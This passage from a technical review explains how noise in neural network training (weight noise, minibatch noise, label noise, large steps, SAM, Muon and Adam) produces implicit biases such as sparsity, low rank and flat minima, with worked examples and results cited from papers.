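With many inputs, the penalty is 2σ² times the sum of the |βⱼ|, each weighted by the mean square of its input. The network then tends to ignore inputs that contribute little. This is sparsity in the inputs the model uses, not activation sparsity. Gradient descent can also find sparse solutions in diagonal networks without noise, but it then has to start from very small weights, which is unnecessary with noise.

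#### Low rank from a product of matrices

The smallest two-layer linear network has one hidden neuron and computes f = vux. At x = 1, the derivatives of f with respect to u and v are v and u, so the penalty is (σ²/2)(u² + v²). For a fixed product β = uv, the penalty is smallest when |u| = |v|, where it equals σ²|β|, which is again the Lasso penalty.

With weight matrices, the prediction is W₂W₁x and the penalty becomes

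(σ²/2n) × (d₂‖W₁Xᵀ‖² + ‖W₂‖²‖X‖²)

where X holds the n inputs as rows, d₂ is the number of outputs, and ‖·‖² adds up the squared entries. Only the product M = W₂W₁ affects the predictions. Choosing the cheapest W₁ and W₂ for each M leaves

(σ²/n) × √d₂ × ‖X‖ × ‖MXᵀ‖∗

The last factor is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. The singular values measure how much the matrix stretches its main directions, and the rank is the number of them that are not zero. A ridge penalty on the entries is the same for a matrix with singular values 3 and 4 as for one whose only nonzero singular value is 5, because the squares sum to 25 in both cases. The nuclear norm is 7 for the first and 5 for the second, so the noise favours networks whose predictions use few independent directions. If each group of inputs has its own hidden neuron, the penalty becomes a group Lasso, which can remove all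 the inputs in a group together.

This preference for low rank does not help align features with neurons, because rotating the hidden layer and undoing the rotation in W₂ leaves every term of the penalty unchanged.

#### ReLU networks

In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and one output, f = Σⱼ vⱼhⱼ, the derivative with respect to the outgoing weight vⱼ is the activation hⱼ. The derivatives with respect to neuron j's incoming weights are vⱼx if the neuron is active, and zero if it is not. With the missing factor ‖x‖² restored, as Orvieto and colleagues do in a footnote, the penalty is

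(σ²/2) × average over examples of Σ over active neurons (hⱼ² + vⱼ²‖x‖²)

A neuron adds nothing to this penalty on examples where it is inactive, so a network could lower the penalty by activating fewer neurons. But gradient descent pushes only weakly in that direction. The term vⱼ²‖x‖² drops abruptly to zero when a neuron switches off, and the gradient does not include that jump. The term hⱼ² does push active neurons towards the threshold, but the push is proportional to hⱼ and fades as they approach it.

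### Wide networks and noise in one layer at a time

The effective loss leaves out terms of higher order in σ, some of which grow with the width of the network. In a linear network with one input, one output, d₁ hidden neurons and noise on both layers, neuron j contributes (vⱼ + σεⱼ)(uⱼ + σδⱼ), which includes the product of two noises, σ²εⱼδⱼ. These products add σ⁴d₁/2 to the average loss at x = 1.

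Suppose σ = 0.1 and the squared weights in each layer add up to 1. The useful penalty, (σ²/2)(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²), is then 0.01 at any width, while the extra term is 0.005 with 100 hidden neurons and 0.5 with 10,000. The extra term is constant in this linear network, so it does not move the minimum, but it comes from random errors in individual predictions that make each gradient less reliable. Orvieto and colleagues call this problem variance explosion and show that it also affects deep linear and ReLU networks.

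Their remedy is to pick one of the M layers at random at each step and add noise of variance Mσ² to its weights. In the two-layer example, half the steps perturb u with variance 2σ² and the other half perturb v with the same variance. The average penalty stays the same, but the noise in u is never multiplied by the noise in v.

The first test was a regression problem with 40 examples and ten inputs, only two of which mattered. Both kinds of noise minimised the regularised loss in a network with 50 hidden neurons, but only layer-wise noise came close with 300. The same pattern appeared in deeper ReLU networks trained on 1,024 images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Both methods improved test accuracy when each of the five hidden layers had 1,000 neurons, but only layer-wise noise improved it when each had 5,000.

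The gain was small in the deepest network tested, a ResNet-18 with about 11 million parameters. Trained with ordinary SGD, the network classified about 94.4% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and layer-wise noise added 0.3 percentage points, averaged over three runs. Noise on all the weights at once helped only when it was very weak, and it reduced accuracy at σ above 0.1. In all these noisy runs, the noise was turned off for the last 15 of the 150 training epochs (passes through the data).

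More recent results give less support for using weight noise to improve generalisation. In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) trained networks for analogue chips, which store weights imprecisely. They perturbed all the weights at once. The table shows the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes.

| Noise level in training | No noise at test | Test noise 0.05 | Test noise 0.07 |
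|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.31% | 56.21% | 47.09% |
| 0.03 | 78.96% | 67.97% | 52.57% |
| 0.05 | 78.69% | 70.43% | 56.55% |
| 0.08 | 77.05% | 70.96% | 61.36% |

Training with noise made the network much more robust to weight noise but slightly less accurate when no noise was added. Jacobson and colleagues scaled the noise to the largest weight in each filter, so the network could not reduce the noise's effect just by enlarging its weights. Their experiment shows that a network can become less sensitive to weight noise while becoming less accurate on new data, though it does not test the layer-wise method.

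### Noise before and after the gradient

Engineers can also add the noise after the gradient step:

wₙ₊₁ = wₙ − η∇L(wₙ) + ξₙ₊₁

This is a discrete version of Langevin dynamics, a model of a particle that rolls downhill while random collisions push it around. Since ξ averages zero and is added after the gradient is computed, the expected step follows the ordinary loss, without a Hessian-trace penalty. The noise also accumulates, so after n steps the total injected noise has variance nσ² in each weight.

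Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues (2022), in *Anticorrelated Noise Injection for Improved Generalization*, changed this rule so that each step also subtracts the previous noise:

wₙ₊₁ = wₙ − η∇L(wₙ) + ξₙ₊₁ − ξₙ

Define zₙ = wₙ − ξₙ, the weights without their current noise. Substituting gives

zₙ₊₁ = zₙ − η∇L(zₙ + ξₙ)

This is the same algorithm as adding noise to the weights before computing the gradient, so anticorrelated noise also penalizes the trace of the Hessian. The injected noise no longer accumulates, because its total after n steps is ξₙ − ξ₀, which has a variance of 2σ² however long training lasts.

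The loss L = ½v²‖u‖², where v is a number and u is a vector of d numbers, shows how correlation between noise steps can affect the flatness of the minimum that training reaches. Every point with v = 0 is a minimum with Hessian trace ‖u‖², so the minima are flatter where u is small. Gradient descent without noise stops at the first minimum it reaches. Noise moves v away from zero, which creates a gradient that shrinks u. But uncorrelated noise with variance σ² per coordinate also increases ‖u‖² directly, by dσ² per step on average. Orvieto and colleagues proved that, for a suitable step size and enough dimensions, gradient descent with uncorrelated noise moves to sharper minima, while sufficiently weak anticorrelated noise leads it to flatter ones.

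A ResNet-18-like network behaved similarly when trained on CIFAR-10 with large batches of 7,500 images, which limited minibatch noise. In one experiment, the noise began only after training had converged. The network with anticorrelated noise then reached almost the accuracy of ordinary small-batch SGD, and recovered much better than the network with uncorrelated noise. In another experiment, with noise from the start, the network with uncorrelated noise did not match the one with anticorrelated noise at any noise level.

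### From flat minima to features

Theorists connect flatness to generalisation through PAC-Bayes bounds, which give an upper limit on a network's average loss on new data when its weights are randomly perturbed. One term in the bound is the average rise in training loss under the perturbation. For Gaussian perturbations of variance s², this is about (s²/2) tr(H), so lowering the Hessian trace tightens the bound if nothing else changes. But another term measures how far the distribution of perturbed weights is from a distribution chosen before training. In the version that Jacobson and colleagues use, this term grows with ‖w‖²/s². A flat minimum with very large weights may therefore have no better guarantee than a sharper one with smaller weights.

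Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, raised a more basic objection based on the rescaling described earlier, which changes the weights of a ReLU network but not its function. In the network f = v × ReLU(ux), with x = 1 and a target of 1, both u = v = 1 and u = 10, v = 0.1 fit the target exactly, but the Hessian trace, u² + v², is 2 in the first case and 100.01 in the second. The two networks give the same output for every input, and their hidden neurons' activations differ only by a factor of ten. Dinh and colleagues proved that rescaling can make the largest curvature at almost any minimum of a ReLU network arbitrarily high.

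This makes the Hessian trace a poor measure for comparing two trained networks. The problem is smaller for the noise penalty, because training with noise determines the scale as well as the function. In the example, training with noise would favour u = v = 1. The Lasso and nuclear-norm formulas give the penalty after the scale has been set this way, and they depend only on the data and the function the network computes.

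Another response is to measure flatness in a way that rescaling cannot change. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) multiplies the curvature by the squared size of the weights. In the example above, the curvature with respect to u is v², and multiplying it by u² gives 1 for both networks. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) rescaled a network during training. Sharpness rose suddenly, but after some further steps the network returned to nearly the same function as before. The same experiments weaken the case for flatness, since measured sharpness fell with longer training even when the function stayed the same.

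Flatness is not a general sign of a better network, even when it is measured in ways that layer-wise rescaling does not affect. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) used two such measures. In one experiment, small networks learned to separate points on two concentric circles. All the networks classified every test point correctly, but their minima became sharper as the circles moved closer together. The sharpness reflected how precise a boundary the task required, not overfitting. In image classifiers, training with weight decay, data augmentation or sharpness-aware minimisation often, but not always, led to sharper minima and better generalisation than training without them.

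#### Sharpness-aware training and low-rank features

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) replaces random noise with a deliberate perturbation. At each step it moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. To first order, this adds a penalty of ρ‖∇L‖ to the loss. Jacobson and colleagues found that SAM protected networks against weak noise on the weights better than training with random noise did, but worked poorly against strong noise.

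SAM also changes features. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* (Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues, 2023) defines the feature rank of a layer as the number of principal components needed to account for 99% of the variance in its activations. The paper compares several published ImageNet classifiers trained with and without SAM. The table gives the results for two of them, a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and an MLP-Mixer, which has no attention layers.

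| Place in the network | ViT, standard | ViT, SAM | Mixer, standard | Mixer, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 412 | 346 | 425 | 369 |
| Three quarters | 467 | 426 | 301 | 477 |
| Last block | 680 | 617 | 695 | 620 |

The rank was lower with SAM everywhere except three quarters of the way through the Mixer.

A small ReLU network shows one way this can happen. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden neurons to imitate one with three. With the strongest SAM setting, all but ten neurons were inactive on every training example, and the feature rank, measured here at a stricter threshold of 99.99%, was 4, compared with 19 under standard training. The weights grew larger, so SAM did not remove neurons by shrinking their weights. Each SAM update includes a component that lowers the pre-activations of active neurons, and enough of these updates can leave a neuron inactive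 on every example.

For a single example with squared error, SAM's penalty is ρ|r|‖∇f‖, and ‖∇f‖² is the same sum over active neurons that appears in the weight-noise penalty for ReLU networks. Random weight noise therefore pushes pre-activations in the same direction as SAM. But SAM's push is proportional to the error and is strongest early in training, while the push from random noise does not depend on the error. The experiments used only SAM, so it is an open question whether random noise would switch off as many neurons.

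The neurons that SAM switched off in the small network were effectively dead, not sparsely active. In a ResNet-18, the share of active neurons in the last block fell from 100% to 77%. In a vision transformer trained to match images with captions, the number of active neurons did not fall, and most of the reduction in rank came from the attention layers. Andriushchenko and colleagues also found no sparsity along the neurons' axes in the residual stream, the running sum that carries information between the transformer's layers.

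Low rank did not explain the improvement in generalisation either. Feature rank kept falling as ρ increased, but test error fell and then rose. Andriushchenko and colleagues also forced the caption-matching model to use low-rank features by adding a narrow layer at the end of each encoder. Image retrieval error fell from 23.3% to 22.7%, but text retrieval error rose from 22.2% to 22.9%. SAM, by comparison, reduced these errors by 4.7 and 3.0 percentage points, respectively. Flatness may not be the cause of the low-rank features, since Mason-Williams and colleagues found that SAM often ends in sharper minima. A more direct explanation is the pressure that SAM puts on activations during training.

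## Noise from minibatches, labels and large steps

The minibatch noise in ordinary SGD shrinks as the network fits the data better, and its direction depends on the current weights. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2023) makes this precise by rewriting SGD as full-batch gradient descent with noisy labels.

### Minibatch noise as label noise

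For the squared error L = (1/2n) Σᵢ rᵢ², where rᵢ is the prediction fᵢ minus the label, an SGD step on one random example makes the same update as a full-batch gradient descent step with changed labels. The changed labels multiply the chosen example's error by n and set the other errors to zero. For example, if two examples have errors of 1 and −0.5, choosing the first is equivalent to lowering its label by 1, which makes its error 2, and lowering the other label by 0.5, which makes its error 0.

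These label changes average to zero over the random choice, and their variance is proportional to the loss, so they vanish once every example has zero error. They can move the weights only along combinations of the gradients ∇fᵢ. By contrast, Gaussian noise of fixed variance added to the weights keeps moving them in every direction, however well the network fits the data.

Injected label noise persists even when the network fits the clean targets perfectly. If the prediction equals the clean target and training adds ε to that target, the error is −ε. The noise adds only a constant to the squared error averaged over the noise, so any effect it has on the weights is an implicit bias.

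### A conserved quantity that noisy steps wear down

Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) show in *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations* how such a bias can arise when one of a model's coefficients is expressed as a product, w = uv. The rescaling symmetry described earlier, which multiplies u and divides v by the same factor, has an associated conserved quantity.

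Let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to w. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, u changes at the rate −gv and v at the rate −gu. Both u² and v² therefore change at the rate −2guv, and their difference stays fixed. Aladrah and colleagues call half of this difference the charge:

χ = (u² − v²)/2

Every minibatch conserves χ under gradient flow, so random sampling alone cannot change it. A real SGD step has a finite size η:

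u′ = u − ηgv

v′ = v − ηgu

When we square both and subtract, the terms in ηguv cancel, which leaves

χ′ = (1 − η²g²)χ

With η = 0.1 and g = 1, the charge χ shrinks by 1% per step and halves in about 69 steps. With η = 0.05, halving takes about 277 steps. Because g appears squared, positive and negative gradients both reduce χ, even though they cancel on average.

Full-batch gradient descent also takes finite steps, but g goes to zero as it converges, so χ stops changing. Noise keeps g² above zero after the average gradient has vanished. If the model fits every example exactly, minibatch noise vanishes too, and only something like label noise can keep χ changing.

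#### From balanced weights to small ones

As χ approaches zero, u and v become equal in size. This alone does not favour a small w, since any value of w has a balanced pair. Aladrah and colleagues therefore ask how many settings of u and v lie near each value of w once χ is zero. Changing coordinates from (u, v) to (w, χ) scales areas by u² + v², which equals 2|w| for balanced pairs. Each nonzero w has two balanced pairs, such as (1, 1) and (−1, −1) for w = 1, so the density of settings is

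2 × 1/(2|w|) = 1/|w|

The density is ten times higher at w = 0.1 than at w = 1. Its negative logarithm, log|w|, acts as a kind of penalty, summed over the coefficients. The coefficients (1, 0.01) and (0.505, 0.505) have the same Lasso penalty, but their logarithms sum to −4.61 and −1.37, so the logarithmic penalty is lower for the nearly sparse pair.

This density is not a probability, and Aladrah and colleagues do not claim that SGD reaches each w in proportion to it. In their derivation, they also hold w fixed while χ shrinks, on the grounds that each step changes w by an amount of order η and χ by one of order η².

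The updates give a more direct reason to expect small weights. Starting from u = 2 and v = 1, a step with g = 1 followed by a step with g = −1, both with η = 0.1, moves the weights to (1.9, 0.8) and then to (1.98, 0.99). The two steps would cancel in a model with a single weight w, but here both weights end up 1% smaller, and their product w falls from 2 to 1.96. The average gradient restores w if the best fit needs w = 2, but if the best fit does not need this coefficient, further pairs of opposite steps keep shrinking it.

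This effect depends on the covariance of the noise. The random push on each of u and v is proportional to the other weight, so both pushes shrink as the weights approach zero. Isotropic Gaussian noise would keep pushing the weights away from zero. According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, HaoChen and colleagues (2021) identified this multiplicative structure as the main reason SGD finds sparse solutions in diagonal linear networks, which multiply each input by its own product uⱼvⱼ.

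#### A parametrisation that prefers −1 and +1

Aladrah and colleagues also run the argument in reverse. The density is infinite where the scaling factor between the two sets of coordinates is zero, which for w = uv happens only at w = 0. To move these points to w = −1 and w = +1, they replace the product with

w = ½v(3u² − v² + 3)

χ = u(u² − 3v² + 3)

Both formulas come from the complex polynomial ζ³ + 3ζ with ζ = u + iv. Its real part is χ and its imaginary part is 2w. The real and imaginary parts of a complex polynomial have perpendicular gradients, so gradient flow on any loss that depends only on w conserves χ. The derivative, 3(ζ² + 1), is zero at ζ = ±i, where u = 0, v = ±1 and w = ±1.

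The SGD update for u is u′ = (1 − 3ηvg)u. If these random factors shrink u towards zero over many steps, the update for v becomes

v′ = v − (3/2)ηg(1 − v²)

At v = 1 and v = −1, the last term is zero for every value of g, so noise can no longer move the weight.

The test was a linear model of 60 interacting spins with 1,770 unknown couplings, each either −1 or +1. The training data were the exact energies of 1,062 random spin configurations, too few for ordinary linear regression. Each training step used one observation and added Gaussian noise to its target. Over ten runs, the new parametrisation recovered the couplings with a summed error of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. The error was 2 × 10⁻¹² for ordinary weights with an explicit penalty for leaving ±1, and 893, or about 0.5 per coupling, for ordinary weights without a penalty.

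The experiment does not isolate the effect of the noise. The search over noise levels covered only standard deviations from 0.6 to 0.8 and included no run of the new parametrisation without noise, and neither baseline had noise on its targets. Aladrah and colleagues also tuned all three methods on the true couplings, which are unavailable in a real problem. They measured the learned weights of a linear model, which has no hidden features.

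### Large steps that keep the noise going

Since minibatch noise fades as the fit improves, its total effect depends on how long training stays away from a perfect fit. A large step size can prolong this phase. With the loss ¼(1 − θ²)² and a step size of 1.2, gradient descent ends up alternating between θ ≈ 0.73 and θ ≈ 1.14, on either side of the minimum at 1. With a step size slightly below 1, it would settle at the minimum. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that SGD can bounce in the same way in a similar model with random inputs. The training loss then plateaus, which they call "loss stabilisation".

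During the plateau, SGD behaves approximately like gradient descent with label noise of constant strength. Andriushchenko and colleagues conjecture that this noise reduces the gradients ∇fᵢ as far as fitting the data allows. They report that Blanc and colleagues (2020) proved a local version: near a minimum, the dynamics tend to reduce Σᵢ‖∇fᵢ‖². Injected weight noise penalises the same sum, and a ReLU network can lower it by activating fewer neurons. The conjecture remains unproved for ReLU networks.

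Andriushchenko and colleagues kept the step size large for different shares of training and then lowered it, using no weight decay or other explicit regulariser. In a diagonal linear network with 80 examples and 200 inputs, 20 of which mattered, keeping the step size large for longer gave sparser coefficients and a lower test loss. Full-batch gradient descent with large steps did not generally find the sparsest solution, so the oscillation from large steps was not enough on its own.

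For ReLU networks, they measured hidden activations directly. Their feature sparsity coefficient is the average share of a layer's neurons that are both active and distinct, counting neurons with a correlation of at least 0.95 as one. The largest tests used DenseNet-100, a deep convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Near the output, the coefficient was typically 50–60% with small steps and 10–20% with larger ones. On CIFAR-100 without momentum or data augmentation, test error was about 60% with small steps and 35% with large ones.

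The coefficient measures features, but it can fall because neurons become selective, die or duplicate one another, and only the first of these makes each neuron's role clearer. The comparison also doesn't separate sparsity from the amount of learning. In related convolutional networks trained with small steps, the early and middle layers stayed very close to their random starting weights. Andriushchenko and colleagues leave open whether the sparser features caused the better generalisation.

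In *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of the learning rate largely disappeared when they compared runs at the same training loss, while batch size left a lasting difference. They tracked gradients, updates and the losses of individual examples, but not features. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' experiments, however, small three-layer networks that reached the same training loss of 0.001 with different step schedules still differed in test loss and feature sparsity.

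### Random labels and sparse activations

Cornacchia, Hazła and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks*, trained classifiers with label noise. At each step, with probability p, they replaced the label with one drawn uniformly from all the classes. They also tried label smoothing, which removes the randomness by spreading a share p of the target probability evenly over the classes.

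| Task and layer | Treatment | Active neurons without it | Active neurons with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypercube task, 240 hidden neurons | Label noise, p = 0.2 | 40% | 20% |
| MNIST digits, 600 hidden neurons | Label noise, p = 0.1 | 25% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10, next-to-last layer of a ResNet-20 | Label smoothing, p = 0.1 | 46.9% | 27.5% |

In the hypercube task, the network had to tell whether a point with 60 coordinates lay on the surface of a cube or of a slightly smaller one. Without noise, it fitted all 240 training examples but had a test error of 49%, barely better than guessing. Label noise lowered the error to 21%, though training took longer. Test error also fell on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, label smoothing made the activations sparser without a clear change in accuracy, as the networks with and without it both classified slightly more than 92% of the test images correctly.

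On MNIST, Cornacchia and colleagues also counted how often each hidden neuron fired for each digit. With label noise, the counts were more concentrated on single digits, which suggests that at least some of the sparsity came from specialisation rather than dead neurons.

Too much label noise makes a network decay. Cornacchia and colleagues trained networks on Gaussian inputs with p = 1, where the labels carry no information. In networks without biases, the weights shrank to almost zero. In networks with biases, the weights stayed larger, but the biases became so negative that the hidden neurons stopped firing on almost every input.

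The shrinking weights follow from what happens when the network gets an example wrong. For a single linear neuron with weights V and a label y of ±1, the update is V′ = V + ηyx, if the loss has slope 1. The squared size of the weights then becomes

‖V′‖² = ‖V‖² + 2ηy(V·x) + η²‖x‖²

When the weights V misclassify an input x with label y, y(V·x) is negative, so a small enough step makes the weights smaller. If V·x = 2, y = −1, ‖x‖ = 1 and the step size η is 0.1, ‖V‖² falls by 0.39. Cornacchia and colleagues proved the same for every layer of a ReLU network with two classes. Random labels keep producing misclassified examples, even after the network has learned the true labels.

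Part of this effect comes from explicit regularisation, because random class labels change the averaged logistic loss. With two classes and p = 0.2, the label is wrong 10% of the time, so the averaged loss is lowest when the predicted probability for the true class is 0.9. Without label noise, the loss keeps falling as that probability approaches 1. Label smoothing uses exactly the same loss as the averaged loss under label noise. Cornacchia and colleagues found that label smoothing also made activations sparser, but less so than label noise, which suggests that the averaged loss accounts for some of the sparsity and the random jitter for the rest.

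According to Cornacchia and colleagues, the work of Blanc and colleagues on regression with noisy targets predicts no regularisation in a network with only one trained layer. Yet Cornacchia and colleagues' own MNIST networks became sparser even when only one layer was trained. The explicit part may also explain this disagreement, because the averaged loss can change without a second trained layer, whereas the charge argument applies only when two weights multiply each other.

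Theory also connects label noise to flat minima. Aladrah and colleagues cite both Blanc and colleagues and *Label noise SGD provably prefers flat global minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) for this result. Flatness describes how little the loss changes as the weights change, and does not identify which features a network has learned.

### Muon and Adam

Large language models are usually trained with optimisers other than plain SGD, and noise can affect these differently. Adam divides each weight's update by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. Muon, a newer method, sets all the nonzero singular values of each weight matrix's gradient to 1.

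*From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) studies how this changes the order of learning. In a linear network with two weight matrices, gradient descent from small weights learns the strongest singular directions of the target first, so its early solutions have low rank. Full-batch Muon gives strong and weak directions equal updates and learns them in parallel.

Small-batch noise restores the difference in speed between directions with strong and weak gradients, which Muon's normalisation otherwise removes. Suppose two directions have gradients of 0.1 and 0.2. Without noise, Muon normalises both to 1. If each gradient first receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, the normalised values are sometimes -1 instead, and they average about 0.08 and 0.16. The weights then move about twice as fast, on average, along the direction with the stronger gradient. Noise with mean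 zero doesn't change the average step of ordinary gradient descent, but it changes Muon's because Muon normalises the gradient after the noise has entered.

In a small matrix problem with five directions to learn, the Muon optimizer learned them one after another with single-example batches and in parallel with the full batch. Jacobs and Burkholz's theory for two layers predicts different growth rates but not the long delays in this experiment. They suggest that the mismatch with the experiment arises because the theory assumes equally strong noise in every direction.

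Jacobs and Burkholz also trained larger models and measured the effective rank of the weight matrices, which estimates how many singular directions a matrix uses substantially. In a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the effective rank of the matrix product that determines attention rose by about 42% from the smallest batches to the largest. In a language model with 162 million parameters, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by only 0.6% at a fixed learning rate, and by 0.3% when the learning rate rose with the batch size. A weight matrix of lower rank limits how many directions a layer can use, but they did not examine the activations or identify any features.

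For Adam, Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, find that the batch size can reverse the effect of a setting. The settings β₁ and β₂ determine how far back Adam averages the gradients and their squares. Without noise, Adam's memory adds a correction to the loss with the coefficient

β₁/(1 − β₁) − β₂/(1 − β₂)

A negative coefficient favours sharper regions. At the common defaults of 0.9 and 0.999 it is 9 − 999 = −990, and when the two settings are equal it is zero. Minibatch noise adds a positive term that grows as the batch shrinks. With β₁ fixed at 0.9, the theory predicts that raising β₂ favours flatter regions when the batch is much smaller than

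2 × (total variance of the per-example gradients) / (squared size of the average gradient)

For much larger batches, raising β₂ has the opposite effect. If the gradient variance is 500 times the squared average, the effect reverses at a batch size of around 1,000.

Cattaneo and Shigida saw this reversal in a small transformer trained repeatedly on the same text, and in a 280-million-parameter Llama-3 model trained on a single pass through about 25 billion tokens. They predict only the direction of the effect, because their derivation drops several terms and replaces the noise level of each weight with a single average. They measured loss, perplexity, sharpness and gradient size, but not internal features. Like the Hessian trace, their sharpness measure depends on the scale of the weights.

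The choice of optimiser can change the features a network learns even without minibatch noise. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a ReLU network with 100 hidden neurons to separate clusters of points, using exact gradients averaged over the whole data distribution. Under gradient descent, almost all the neurons aligned with a single axis, and the network learned a straight boundary. Under Adam, the neurons aligned with three directions, and the boundary bent to follow the clusters. A difference between neurons trained with SGD and neurons trained with Adam is therefore not evidence about noise unless the experiment also varies the batch size under each optimiser.

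## How larger noise produces sparse, specialised neurons

The squared-Jacobian penalty describes noise that is too weak to switch neurons on or off. Bricken and colleagues studied stronger noise, starting from their finding that adding the squared Jacobian to the loss instead of using noise did not produce sparse activations or the specialised filters that real noise produced. They did not report activity levels for this result. They also propose that the need to handle noise is a key cause of sparse firing in the brain, where an estimated 15% of neurons fire at any moment. A popular explanation is that sparse firing saves energy.

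### Averaging noise through a ReLU

Take one hidden neuron with incoming weights w and pre-activation z on the clean input. Input noise of standard deviation σ adds w·ε to z. This addition is Gaussian with standard deviation s = σ‖w‖. Let η be the resulting change in the neuron's activation:

η = ReLU(z + w·ε) − ReLU(z)

If z is far above zero, η is simply w·ε, and the positive and negative changes balance. If z is far below zero, η is almost always zero. Near the threshold the average of η is positive, as in the earlier example of a neuron at exactly zero. Writing a = |z|/s for the distance from the threshold,

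average of η = s × (φ(a) − a × Φ(−a))

where φ(a) is the height of the standard Gaussian curve at a, and Φ(−a) is the share of a Gaussian that lies more than a standard deviations below its mean. At a = 1 the average is s × (0.242 − 0.159) = 0.083s. The table also gives the average of η², which measures how much noise the neuron passes on.

| Clean pre-activation z | Average of η | Average of η² |
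|---|---|---|
| −2s | 0.008s | 0.006s² |
| −s | 0.083s | 0.075s² |
| 0 | 0.40s | 0.50s² |
| s | 0.083s | 0.76s² |
| 2s | 0.008s | 0.96s² |

Now consider one output of the network, with outgoing weights vⱼ and a clean error r, the output minus the target. Noise changes this output by Σⱼ vⱼηⱼ, so the average squared error is

r² + 2r Σⱼ vⱼ avg(ηⱼ) + Σⱼ vⱼ² avg(ηⱼ²) + Σⱼ≠ₖ vⱼvₖ avg(ηⱼηₖ)

The derivation uses no Taylor expansion, so the result holds for noise of any size. Bricken and colleagues interpret the three added terms as three pressures on the neurons.

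The terms in ηⱼ² are smallest when neurons stay off. A neuron at −2s passes on less than 1/160 as much noise as one at 2s. The network can't switch off every neuron because it still has to reconstruct its input, but each active neuron has to improve the reconstruction enough to make up for the noise it lets through.

The terms in the average of ηⱼ are largest at the threshold. The paper interprets this to mean that a neuron's pre-activation should be far below zero on most inputs and far above zero on the few where its output is useful. This inference is the weakest part of the argument. Both r and vⱼ can be negative, in which case a shift in the neuron's average output may reduce the error. A network can also learn to correct for a predictable shift. The average squared error equals the squared error of the average output plus the output's variance. The variance does not favour pre-activations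 far above the threshold, because for a single neuron it rises steadily with z, from 0.07s² at −s to 0.34s² at the threshold and 0.75s² at s. In the trained networks, the pre-activations of individual neurons had a negative centre and a long tail to the right, but no second peak above the threshold.

The terms in ηⱼηₖ depend on how similar two neurons' filters are. If both neurons are well above the threshold, the average of ηⱼηₖ is σ² wⱼ·wₖ. Suppose both filters have length 1 and both outgoing weights are 1. The noise in the output then has variance 4σ² if the filters are identical and 2σ² if they are perpendicular, so noise adds less to the loss when the neurons respond to different parts of the input. The reverse is true if the outgoing weights have opposite signs, because similar filters then cancel each other's noise.

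A neuron cannot escape these pressures by enlarging its incoming weights and bias, since that increases z and s by the same factor.

The table also suggests why the Jacobian penalty failed. Like part of the weight-noise penalty, it drops abruptly when a neuron switches off, and the gradient does not include that drop. Real noise makes the drop gradual, so gradient descent can reduce the average of η² by making the bias more negative. For example, lowering z from 0 to −s reduces this average from 0.50s² to 0.075s².

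#### Sigmoid and tanh units

Noise passes through an activation function only where the function has a slope. ReLU is flat only for negative inputs, so a ReLU neuron can block noise only by being off. A sigmoid flattens at both ends, where its output is near 0 or 1, and tanh flattens where its output is near −1 or 1. Sigmoid and tanh neurons block noise just as well when they are fully on, so noise pushes their outputs towards extreme values without making them sparse.

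Bricken and colleagues tested this on several activation functions, including a mirrored ReLU that is flat on the positive side. In each case, stronger noise moved pre-activations towards the flat regions. Networks using ReLU, GELU or ELU, which flatten only on the negative side, generally became sparse.

The paper's main text says that sigmoid networks did not become sparse, but its appendix shows that they became somewhat sparse on CIFAR-10 pixels, though less so than ReLU or GELU networks. The measurement depends on a cutoff, because a sigmoid never outputs exactly zero. The paper counts a neuron as off if its activation is below 0.0001, which for a sigmoid requires a pre-activation below about −9.2. With the same cutoff, neither sigmoid nor GELU networks were sparse at all on a different version of the dataset.

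### What the autoencoders learned

That other version of CIFAR-10 replaces each photograph with an embedding, a list of 256 numbers computed by a network already trained on ImageNet. The main experiment used these embeddings to imitate conditions inside a deeper network. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders (networks that reconstruct their input) with 10,000 hidden neurons and noise of up to σ = 10. With stronger noise, a smaller share of neurons was active on each image, and three runs from different random starting weights gave almost identical results.

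The biases produced much of this sparsity. They started at zero and drifted towards nearly the same negative value in every neuron, and the lengths of the incoming weight vectors also converged. As a result, almost the same number of neurons fired for every image. Replacing the 10,000 biases with a single shared one barely changed performance or sparsity. Under the strongest noise, activity fell only after a delay, because the weights had to shrink before the biases could have much effect. Networks that started with smaller weights became sparse sooner.

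The relationship between noise and sparsity also held with 100, 1,000 and 100,000 neurons, on four other sets of inputs, and with two other types of noise.

In networks trained on raw pixels, the 3,072 incoming weights of a neuron form a picture of what it detects. These pictures looked random without noise, but with noise of around 0.3 to 1.5, many became Gabor filters or centre-surround filters. Gabor filters are striped patches that respond to edges at one angle, and centre-surround filters respond to a spot that differs from its surroundings. Cells in the visual cortex and the retina have similar filters. The resemblance increased as training continued, in one case for 19,000 passes through the data.

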